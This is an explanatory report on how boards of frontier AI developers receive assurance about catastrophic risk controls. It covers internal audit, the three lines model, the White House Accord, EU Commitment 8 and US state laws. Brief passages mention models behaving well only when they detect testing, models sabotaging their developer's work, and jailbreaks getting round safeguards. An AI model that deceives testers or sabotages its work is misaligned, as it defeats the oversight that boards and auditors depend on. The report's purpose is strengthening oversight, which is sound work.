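# Board reporting and audit assurance for catastrophic AI risk controls

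## How a board learns whether safety controls work

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI systems and use safety controls to keep them from causing mass harm. Staff test new models for dangerous abilities before release, filter user requests, guard the trained model files against theft and restrict what AI agents may do on their own. Each company's board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing the risk. Directors use board reporting and audit assurance to find out whether the controls work and how far to trust the people who say they do.

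An auditor would call each of these measures a control. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) writes the professional standards for internal auditors, and its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a control as any action that management, the board or anyone else takes to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. A catastrophic risk control is a control against mass harm.

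Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that people in the field commonly group catastrophic AI risks into three technical domains: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in harmful ways. Some of the harm can start before any customer uses the model. An employee might misuse an unreleased system, or a foreign state might steal the weights, the trained parameters that let whoever holds them run the model without the developer's restrictions. Gomez and colleagues also count weak oversight and competitive haste among the causes of catastrophe. Tests on a model reveal very little about either, which is one reason the question of whether safety controls work reaches the board.

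### Directors and executives

A board sets a company's direction, decides how much risk the company will accept and can replace the chief executive. It delegates nearly everything else to executive management, meaning the chief executive and the senior officers who run the company and its controls. The IIA's paper on the three lines model (2020) notes that in some jurisdictions the chief executive also sits on the board and may even chair it. Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. The audit committee oversees financial reporting, the auditors and often risk controls.

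Non-executive directors, who hold no management post, work part-time and see what executives show them. Executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board (the principal) is accountable for risk oversight while the executives (its agents) do the work and hold the information.

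A board can be misled even if no one lies. Suppose a developer has promised to pause if its safeguards are inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would be expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett adds that the people who build a model often run the tests on it during training, and that they may play down a worrying result without noticing. Before the result reaches a director, it may pass through several people who would all prefer to release the model.

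The best-known dispute of this kind occurred at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. Because many details were not public, Schuett treats the episode cautiously and does not claim that an internal audit function would have changed the outcome. Still, a board that distrusts its main source of information and has no other is in a bad position to make a major decision.

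### One control, followed through

A release gate is a rule that a new model can't go to customers until a named person has signed off and the model either scores below a danger threshold on specified tests or has matching safeguards in place. For example, a developer might use one when its next model may be good at breaking into computer networks.

To operate the gate, engineers test the model on hacking tasks, other engineers fit a classifier that blocks harmful requests, and an executive reads the results and signs off or refuses.

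A risk team supervises the gate and advises on the decision but does not make it. The team helps set the threshold and reads the test results before the executive does. It might ask why the testers gave the model only an hour per task when a real attacker would give it a week. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the team can object or escalate the matter. In doing so, it is still helping management make a good decision about this particular model.

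An auditor of the gate does not decide whether the model ships, and ideally did not help build the gate. She reviews the records of the past year's releases and assesses both design effectiveness, which is whether the gate would stop a dangerous model if everyone followed it, and operating effectiveness, which is whether everyone did follow it. Suppose the signature came the day after launch in two of nine releases. She writes this up as a finding, which the IIA defines as a determination that a gap exists between the criteria (what ought to happen) and the condition (what does happen).

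Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a finding in a board report. Investigators cannot work out what went wrong in an incident because the company's standard retention policy has already deleted too much of each conversation from the logs. The auditors rate the problem medium, explain that it makes a repeat incident more likely, and recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, perhaps for 90 days. Management responds with a due date, and a specific person or post is responsible for the fix. The auditors later check for evidence that the fix was made.

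An audit of the release gate can stop too early if it checks only signatures and minutes. Gomez and colleagues class this as governance-level work, and it takes little work because it relies mostly on interviews and documents. But every signature can be in order even when the underlying tests are worthless. They cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers then exploited. So the auditor also has to check at the model level whether the hacking tests would detect a dangerous ability, and at the system level whether monitoring would catch misuse after release. The paper's sample audit plan allots 100 days to the cyber evaluation and another 100 to the safety classifier, so these checks require more than one auditor with a checklist.

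### The three lines model

Companies outside AI have a standard way of dividing up these jobs, called the three lines model. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a risk-software vendor, cites a 2003 paper by Britain's financial regulator that used the phrase "three lines of defence" and noted that many firms already worked that way. The IIA formalised the model in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a further revision, dated 8 July 2026 and aimed mainly at boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) and Protecht's commentary both say the core structure is unchanged.

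At an AI developer the lines would fall roughly as follows.

| Role | Who would hold it | Part in the release gate |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Research, product and security teams, and the executives over them | Run the tests, fit the safeguards, decide on release |
| Second line | Chief risk officer, compliance staff, the team that advises on danger thresholds | Advise, monitor and challenge |
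| Third line | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive | Test whether the gate is well designed and whether people follow it |

The board oversees all three lines, and external evaluators and regulators are separate from them. The IIA says the lines are roles rather than departments, so one team can hold two of them. For example, a safety team that builds the misuse filter and also advises on whether it is good enough belongs to both the first and second lines.

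For a board, the most important boundary is between the risk team and internal audit. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and in some regulated banks the law requires it. But in the IIA's view, she is never fully independent of management, because her advice is part of how management decides. Internal auditors stay independent by keeping out of those decisions, and they don't give assurance on anything they run or recently ran. If the chief audit executive takes on part of the company's risk management, the board needs a qualified third party to audit that part.

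According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells directors how large the risk is and what the company has done about it, while the chief audit executive tells them how far they can trust that report. In the release gate example, the risk officer might write that the new model remains below the cyber threshold and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The audit executive might write that the testers used an earlier version of the model and that nobody has checked whether the result applies to the new one. Both statements can be true, but a board that saw only the risk officer's report would approve the release with more confidence than it should.

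This is why the IIA wants the board to hire and dismiss the chief audit executive, approve the audit plan and meet her without management present. Auditors call this the functional reporting line. A separate administrative line, which covers expenses and office matters, may run to an executive.

Protecht complains that guidance the IIA issued alongside the 2026 revision lets internal auditors do work that risk teams commonly do, and that the proposed safeguards do not fully resolve concerns about auditors reviewing their own advice. This problem would be acute for an AI developer, because so few people understand both auditing and frontier models. The engineer best able to audit a capability test may well be the one who designed it, so Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period before technical staff audit controls they helped to build.

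Too much reporting can also overwhelm directors. A board may receive separate reports from risk, compliance, internal audit and outside evaluators, each with its own terms and scales. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature effort to combine such reports.

It is unclear how much of this structure AI developers have. Schuett reviewed public information when GPT-4o was among the newest models and found no sign of an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee at the leading developers. He acknowledged that they might have these under other names or out of public view, and his review is now old. Gomez and colleagues, writing in December 2025, still found little evidence of company-wide assurance over governance and controls.

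### What internal audit is not

The IIA defines internal auditing as an independent, objective assurance and advisory service that evaluates and improves governance, risk management and control. Assurance is a statement that raises confidence in those processes by comparing them with set criteria. The IIA also counts managers vouching for their own work as a kind of assurance, but the word is more useful if we keep it for conclusions from someone independent of the work.

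Several other activities sound similar to internal audit, including model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. METR, a research organisation that runs such tests, might report that a model can complete certain hacking tasks unaided. This is evidence about the model, whereas an internal auditor would want to know whether the company chose the right tests, acted on the results, and released the same version it tested.

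People in AI also use "internal audit" for any check that a company does on itself. Schuett separates this loose sense from the corporate one. A red team is a group of staff who attack their own company's model to find its weaknesses. To be an internal audit function, even an expert and sceptical red team would need to be independent of management, have a remit over the company's risk practices and report directly to the board. Internal auditors need not be employees. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024, according to Gomez and colleagues.

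AI developers publish security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2, for which an outside assessor compares information-security practices with a standard. A company could hold all of them and still have no working release gate. A financial audit is even less relevant to safety controls, because the accounting firm checks whether the company prepared its accounts under recognised accounting rules. A clean opinion provides no information about whether the company's model could help someone make a pathogen.

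### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept all of this still disagree about who should check the controls and which directors should hear the result. Some argue that developers should have an internal audit function that reports to the audit committee, as banks already do. Its auditors would work inside the company's security perimeter, where they could see logs and question staff in ways few outsiders can.

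Others would send the results to a specialist safety committee. Directors chosen for their accounting knowledge may not be able to judge a capability test, and a crowded audit agenda leaves them little time to learn. A committee that handles only safety could follow the subject closely.

Advocates of outside checking reply that everyone inside the company depends on it, whichever committee they report to. They want external auditors or regulators who have a right of access and can report to someone besides the board. Many people combine the two positions. Schuett, for example, argues for internal audit and also thinks regulation will eventually be necessary.

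What a board learns about safety controls depends heavily on whether reporting lines protect auditors from executives. In principle, an auditor who reports to the board can deliver bad news without going through the chief executive. But Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors.

The camps also differ on how much assurance anyone can give. An auditor may be able to give reasonable assurance (high confidence based on ample evidence) that staff followed the release gate, but only limited assurance (based on thinner evidence) that the gate would stop a dangerous model. If limited assurance is the best available, the choice of auditor matters less.

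Even when directors receive an accurate and alarming report, they may still approve the release because they do not understand the report or because delay would cost too much. If this is likely, the case for reporting to someone outside the company is much stronger.

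## What laws, codes and pledges now require boards to hear

By the end of 2026, most of the leading US developers had promised their government that an independent board committee would receive the results of internal and external checks on their safety controls. A year earlier, several had signed a European Union code with a similar commitment. American law demands less than these commitments. California requires large developers to pass staff safety warnings to their directors. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but its audit provision doesn't mention the board. Under older rules, directors of listed companies must hear from auditors, but mainly about the accounts.

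### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article from a conservative news site, quotes most of it. Each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits:

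1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from breaking into technical systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
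4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the people running the controls and both sets of auditors, receives reports from all of them, and ensures that problems get fixed.

This looks like the three lines model, but the signatories called only the external auditor and the board committee "independent", not the internal team. A company could therefore keep its pledge by giving the internal checks to a team under its head of research, which the IIA would not consider internal audit.

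The checks are also narrow. The internal team and the outside auditor both assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which is a test of operating effectiveness. If staff run the release gate's one-hour hacking test properly and the executive signs on time, the gate is operating as intended. Challenging the one-hour limit itself would be a question of design effectiveness. An auditor could point out that the first layer calls for "robust" controls, but the Accord doesn't define the word.

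The fourth layer is the most useful to directors, because executives would no longer be their only source of information about the controls. The signatories did not choose between an audit committee and a safety committee, or agree on what the committee must do if it hears something alarming. The National Law Review lists other omissions, including auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods and any duty to publish the results. The company chooses and pays its own auditor. There is no penalty for breaking the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

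Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### The first deadlines under the Accord

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), names the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, among the force's four leaders. They have 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the White House's AI task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October.

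The companies' own deadlines came out of a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

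Oddly, the companies have agreed to hire an auditor a month before they must have any minimum standards to audit against. Directors who meet in January will probably hear about appointments and plans, since an auditor who started in late December will have had little time to test anything. The agenda is also narrower than the Accord's. A company can comply with the Accord by having a team, an auditor and a committee, even if the auditor's report is terrible.

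The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually provide better criteria. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The firm also notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. The Accord acknowledges that it may make sense to put its steps into law over time.

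Nvidia did create a new board committee that autumn, but to oversee chip exports rather than model safety. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Sets Up Board Committee To Oversee National Security, Chip Export Controls* describes three directors who will meet at least quarterly, sometimes without management, and retain their own outside experts. Two company teams report directly to the committee, and to the interim chief executive on day-to-day operations. A safety committee with the same arrangements would go well beyond anything the Accord specifies.

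### The European Union's Commitment 8

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Its Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for managing that risk, and is closer to the three lines model than the Accord is.

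A signatory assigns four responsibilities. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk. Executives and their teams own and manage the risks. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and can't also run research or product development. Someone such as a chief audit executive gives the board or the independent body assurance on whether the company's risk processes are adequate, with support from an internal audit function or its equivalent and from outside assurance where appropriate.

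Adequacy covers more than whether controls operate as intended. Under this wording, an auditor could tell directors that the one-hour hacking test is too short even if staff ran it perfectly. However, the Code treats this detailed division as one sufficient way to meet the commitment and lets companies adapt it to their structure and size, so a developer with no internal audit function is not automatically in breach.

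Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for these models are binding and have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it manages systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it has since promised Washington a board committee, which the Code also provides for.

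### California and New York

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

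A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and report serious incidents to the state.

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Staff can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It can leave out any officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

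An employee reporting channel lets directors hear bad news without relying on an executive's summary. But an employee's warning is not assurance, because nobody independent has tested whether it is correct. The company runs the channel and writes the responses. A quarter with no disclosures could mean that the controls are working or that staff are afraid to report. In a small team, executives may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report.

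New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, a developer must describe in detail its internal governance practices and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks and insurers. The Act does not require audits and has no equivalent of California's channel for staff to reach directors.

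Neither state requires a developer's framework to give the board a role, but both require the developer to comply with whatever the framework contains. If a company writes in its framework that a board committee will receive an independent report before every major release, skipping the report becomes a breach of state law. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A cautious board could use this to bind future executives, but the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

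The two states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition gives the White House Accord slightly more force than it has on its own. If a company falsely announced that its board committee had reviewed the external auditor's report, it would face no penalty under the Accord, but New York could seek one from January 2027.

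### Illinois's compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement takes effect a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York law have no equivalent audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move from relying on documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

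The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that left the state Senate, requires a large developer to retain a third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act's framework and disclosure duties. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

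The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also describe the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest.

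Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must also keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

This list of recipients does not include the board. A chief executive could choose the auditor, receive the report and oversee the redactions before any director sees it. Some directors might first learn of the findings from the company's website. A board may demand the full report or hire the auditor itself, and a sensible board would do both, but the audit provision does not require either.

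The audit is also limited because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has a framework covering the required topics and follows it, and a company can comply with a weak framework. Her detailed assessment of internal controls gives her some room to criticise a badly designed release gate. How far she goes will depend on what auditors come to treat as good practice, because the Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without setting out any for AI safety.

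Illinois also requires confidential channels for staff to raise safety concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. A developer may be able to comply through a federal regime instead, but only if that regime requires equivalent independent audits. The White House Accord is unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

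### Who may act as an auditor

Neither the Accord nor the Illinois Act sets up a licence for safety auditors. However, Crowell & Moring reported in October 2026 that California had new laws creating a process to validate AI auditors.

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that earned a certificate some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let members of the public report misconduct by an enrolled auditor.

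Neither version would have required a developer to commission an audit or show one to its directors. They could help a board indirectly, by giving directors evidence of an external auditor's competence from a source other than management when management has chosen the auditor.

### Rules for listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10A-3, which implements part of the act, a US exchange generally can't list a company unless every member of its audit committee is an independent director, who can't, for instance, accept consulting fees from the company. The committee, not the chief executive, must appoint, pay and oversee the financial auditor. It must also provide a confidential channel for staff complaints about accounting and auditing.

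The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) goes further and requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. The audit committee must also meet the internal auditors separately from management. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia all trade on Nasdaq, so the exchange does not require them to have internal auditors, although large companies commonly do.

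These rules apply only to companies with listed securities. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when they signed the Accord.

A listed developer could follow every rule and never audit its release gate. Rules on accounting complaints would not cover an engineer's warning about a faulty bioweapons filter. The NYSE's reference to risk management is broad enough to cover safety controls, but a company could fill its audit plan with payroll, procurement and data centre contracts. Directors of Delaware companies also have a general duty of oversight, which courts define. Crowell & Moring notes that in 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended requiring companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. Such disclosure would tell investors more about board oversight, but would not necessarily give directors more information about the controls.

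To list in the US, a private developer would have to publish a prospectus naming its directors and identifying which are independent. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, published prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Hong Kong exchange requires audit, remuneration and nomination committees, but not a safety committee. Under its governance code, companies should have an internal audit function or explain why they do not, and boards should review operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. That review could cover a release gate, although the code has no specific provision for catastrophic AI risk.

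### The rules compared

| Rule | Who checks the controls | Who receives the result | From | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal team and independent external auditor | Independent board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; first committee meeting due by 31 January 2027 | No |
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Internal auditors or equivalent, with outsiders as appropriate | Board committee or other independent body | Code published July 2025; EU enforcement powers from August 2026 | The Code is voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it bind |
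| California SB 53 | No compulsory independent check; staff can report concerns | Officers and directors receive staff reports quarterly | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory independent check | A state office and the public receive the developer's own summaries | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent third party, every year | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes |
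| California SB 813 and AB 1405, 2025 versions | Certifying bodies or auditors that the state designates or enrols | No duty to tell the board | New auditor laws reported October 2026 | Neither version made developers commission an audit |
| SEC Rule 10A-3 | Financial auditor, for the accounts | Audit committee | Adopted 2003 | Yes, for listed companies |
| NYSE rule | Internal audit | Management and audit committee | Adopted 2003 | Yes, for companies on the NYSE |
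| Nasdaq | No internal audit requirement | Audit committee hears the financial auditor under Rule 10A-3 | In force | Rule 10A-3 binds |

Who learns of the two late signatures at the release gate depends on which rule applies. An auditor working under the Accord reports them to a board committee, and the public may never hear of them. In an Illinois audit in 2028, she records them as a deviation if the company's framework requires a signature before launch. The state and the public then get a redacted report, but the audit provision does not specifically require the company to give it to the directors.

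In California, an engineer who notices the late signatures can report them anonymously as a breach of the framework. The directors should see her report within about three months, but by then both models would have been on the market for some time.

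## The case for internal auditors who report to the audit committee

An internal auditor could catch late signatures at a release gate without waiting for an engineer to complain. She can compare the launch records with the sign-off records at any time and take the result straight to a director. Schuett and Gomez and colleagues think AI developers need someone in this position, and the IIA makes the same case for all kinds of organisations.

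The argument for internal auditors starts with the safety framework, the published policy in which a developer ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anyone can read the framework, but very few people can find out whether staff follow it. Schuett worries that teams will comply only superficially, so he proposes that auditors attend the meetings, interview the staff and read the documents. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing as a warning, because audits found that its staff systematically failed to follow the documented procedures for the 737 MAX.

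External auditors could do the same work if the company let them in, but internal auditors already work there, so they learn how the teams really behave and can return three months later to check whether a fix has lasted.

Frameworks have also given directors decisions to make. When Schuett wrote, OpenAI's framework let the board overrule senior management, and Anthropic's required the board to approve changes to it. Directors will use these powers badly if they think the framework is working when the company never implemented part of it.

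Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better information security. But this may be because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors, and none of the studies covers a frontier AI developer.

### How the auditor answers to directors

The IIA's *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) took effect on 9 January 2025 and contain 15 principles, each with detailed requirements. They are professional rules rather than law. A company applies them through an internal audit charter, which the board approves. The charter sets out what the auditors may examine, their position in the company and whom they report to.

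CalSTRS's *Model Internal Audit Charter* (2024), a template from the pension fund for California's teachers, lets auditors choose what to audit and how often, set the scope of each audit and issue the results. They can also call on specialists from inside or outside the organisation. If a head of research chose the subjects instead, the auditors might spend years on minor matters such as travel expenses rather than catastrophic risk controls. An AI developer's charter should probably also name unreleased models, internal AI agents and the logs of both, to prevent disputes over whether research systems are in scope.

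Another template, *Internal Audit Charter for [name of organization]*, has the chief audit executive report functionally to the board and administratively to the chief executive or an equivalent officer. Functional reporting gives the board control over her appointment, removal and audit plan, and under the Standards the board also approves her budget. Executives can comment on candidates, but they can't appoint or dismiss a chief audit executive by themselves. At least once a year she confirms to the board that the internal audit function is independent, and she must disclose anything that has impaired its independence.

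Her pay is less well protected. The Standards ask the board to give senior management its views on her performance and pay, which leaves room for executives to make the final decision. At an AI developer, a bonus or share grant tied to a launch would give her the same reason to approve the launch as everyone else has. A careful committee would set her pay itself and rule out bonuses or share grants tied to launches.

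Internal audit's functional reporting line typically runs to the audit committee, according to Schuett. An audit committee already knows how to question auditors, meet them privately and follow up on overdue fixes, while a new committee would have to learn. In a US-listed company, all audit committee members are also independent directors. The case for internal audit still holds if it reports to a different committee. Gomez and colleagues say that when a board delegates approval of the audit plan, it typically does so to a risk committee.

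If the chief audit executive concludes that executives have accepted more risk than the organisation is willing to bear, the Standards also require her to raise it with senior management and, if that fails, with the board. She is not responsible for resolving the risk herself.

This duty is only useful if the directors have said how much risk they will accept. A bank's board can set a limit in dollars, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model helps to cause a catastrophe. A developer's board might instead set a rule, such as that no model above the cyber threshold runs anywhere without a sign-off. An auditor can tell when executives have broken that rule, but she can't judge their decisions against a statement that the board takes safety seriously.

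### From a list of risks to an audit plan

Auditors can't examine everything every year. Gomez and colleagues recommend a risk-based approach, in which auditors spend most of their time where the most risk remains despite the controls. Auditing each department in turn would instead give payroll the same attention as a bioweapons filter.

The auditors begin by reading the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework. Then they work from a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong with a score for each. In the paper's illustrative register, cyber misuse, theft of the model weights by a state, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons each score 15. The risk that a test misses a dangerous capability scores 10, and staff misuse of an unreleased model scores 8.

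Three of the five risks in this register, including misuse by staff, have no date of last assessment. A low score means little if nobody has assessed the risk. An auditor who worked down from the highest scores might never reach staff misuse, so she needs to challenge the scores as well as use them.

The next step is to trace how a risk could cause harm and identify which controls should prevent it. For cyber misuse, the company has to work out what the model can do, decide whether to deploy it, block harmful outputs, detect misuse that gets through and respond to it. Each of these becomes an auditable unit, something auditors could examine in a single audit. Some units, such as incident response, protect against several risks. Auditors call the full list of units the audit universe.

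The chief audit executive draws up a plan from this list, and the board or its committee approves it. The paper's sample plan starts with the cyber evaluation, then covers the safety classifier, and allots 80 days in the third quarter to incident response because that capability is untested. Directors should also ask what the plan leaves out, since even three excellent audits give them no assurance about weight security if none of the three covers it. They should expect the plan to change during the year, because a new model can change the risks before the next annual plan is due.

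### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Each level costs a different amount and gives the board a different kind of answer.

| Level | A question the auditor might ask | Cost and skills | How fast the answer goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the hacking test show what an attacker could get from the model? | High; needs scarce AI specialists | Fast, as models and attacks change |
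| System | Would the company notice misuse and stop it? | Medium; many IT audit skills carry over | More slowly |
| Governance | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | Low; mostly interviews and documents | Slowest |

Model-level audits deal most directly with the danger, though they would not help if somebody stole the model's weights. Schuett lists several ways a developer's tests could mislead it: the company may never have tested for a particular ability, a laboratory result may not hold in the real world, or a model may behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests and ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what tests other developers run. An auditor with the technical skill could also test the model for deception.

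At the system level, auditors can draw on decades of work on IT and cybersecurity, including published frameworks such as COBIT and the one from NIST, the US standards agency. They can also hire an outside red team to attack the company's defences. System-level audits can show whether the company would detect a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

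A new audit team will probably be tempted to start with governance, because the work is familiar and takes few resources. That is reasonable as long as the report makes the limits of that work obvious, because a director can easily take "the release process works well" to mean "the model is safe".

### Who does the work

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire a firm to supply nearly all of them, or combine the two, which auditors call co-sourcing.

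Internal auditors know the systems and can keep sensitive material inside the company, but outsiders may object that the company is auditing itself. An outside firm can start quickly and has experience in planning audits and reporting the results, but it knows less about the developer's technology, needs access to more secrets, and may want to sell the developer consulting or software. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists as needed.

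Co-sourcing works best if the company's own team keeps control of the plan and the findings. Otherwise it may be unclear who has to follow up a problem. The Standards also require the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work, so she doesn't need to repeat a good external test.

Gomez and colleagues cite METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report as an example of how to limit what outsiders see. The report covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. This reduced the security risk but meant relying on the company's answers. In a co-sourced audit, the chief audit executive could check those answers against the evidence. Otherwise, the outside specialist's name may give the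 directors more confidence than they should have.

### An invented example: three missing sign-offs

In a hypothetical example, a developer's framework requires the head of safety to sign off before staff or AI agents inside the company start using a new model. The auditor examines the first half of the year and finds that three of the 40 internal deployments had no sign-off.

The auditor starts from the computing cluster's records of which models ran, because a deployment that skipped the safety team's sign-off would leave nothing in the team's sign-off folder. She matches 37 deployments to sign-offs and asks the engineers about the other three. If someone had approved them by email, this would only be a filing problem, but nobody can find an approval.

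The failure rate is 7.5%. Because she checked every deployment, this figure is exact for the period, provided the cluster's records are complete. If she had instead drawn a random sample of 40 from 400 deployments, the best estimate would be 30 missing sign-offs, but with 95% confidence the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to about 80. She has to state in her report whether she checked every deployment or a sample, because "3 of 40" looks the same either way.

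The capabilities of the three models matter more than the percentage. Two were small variants of a model that the head of safety had already approved. The third was a new, more capable model whose hacking tests were not finished. Coding agents with access to the company's source code used it for 19 days.

The auditor then looks for the cause. The deployment tool lets staff launch a model even if no one has signed. In the third case, the research lead thought a "pilot" didn't count as a deployment. So people did not follow the control, and its design made it easy to forget.

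She drafts a finding and sends it to the managers involved so that they can correct mistakes. They point out that the agents had no internet access, which she confirms and adds to the draft. They also ask her to lower the rating from high to medium because the new model later scored below the danger threshold. She reports the score but keeps the rating, because nobody knew the score while the agents were using the model.

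### The paper that reaches the committee

The Standards require an audit report to give the findings and their significance, any limits on the audit's scope, and who will act by when. For a catastrophic risk control, directors also need to know what the failure could have led to. Two pages would be enough for this finding:

| Part of the paper | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The sign-off control did not work reliably from January to June. Three of 40 internal deployments went ahead without a sign-off. |
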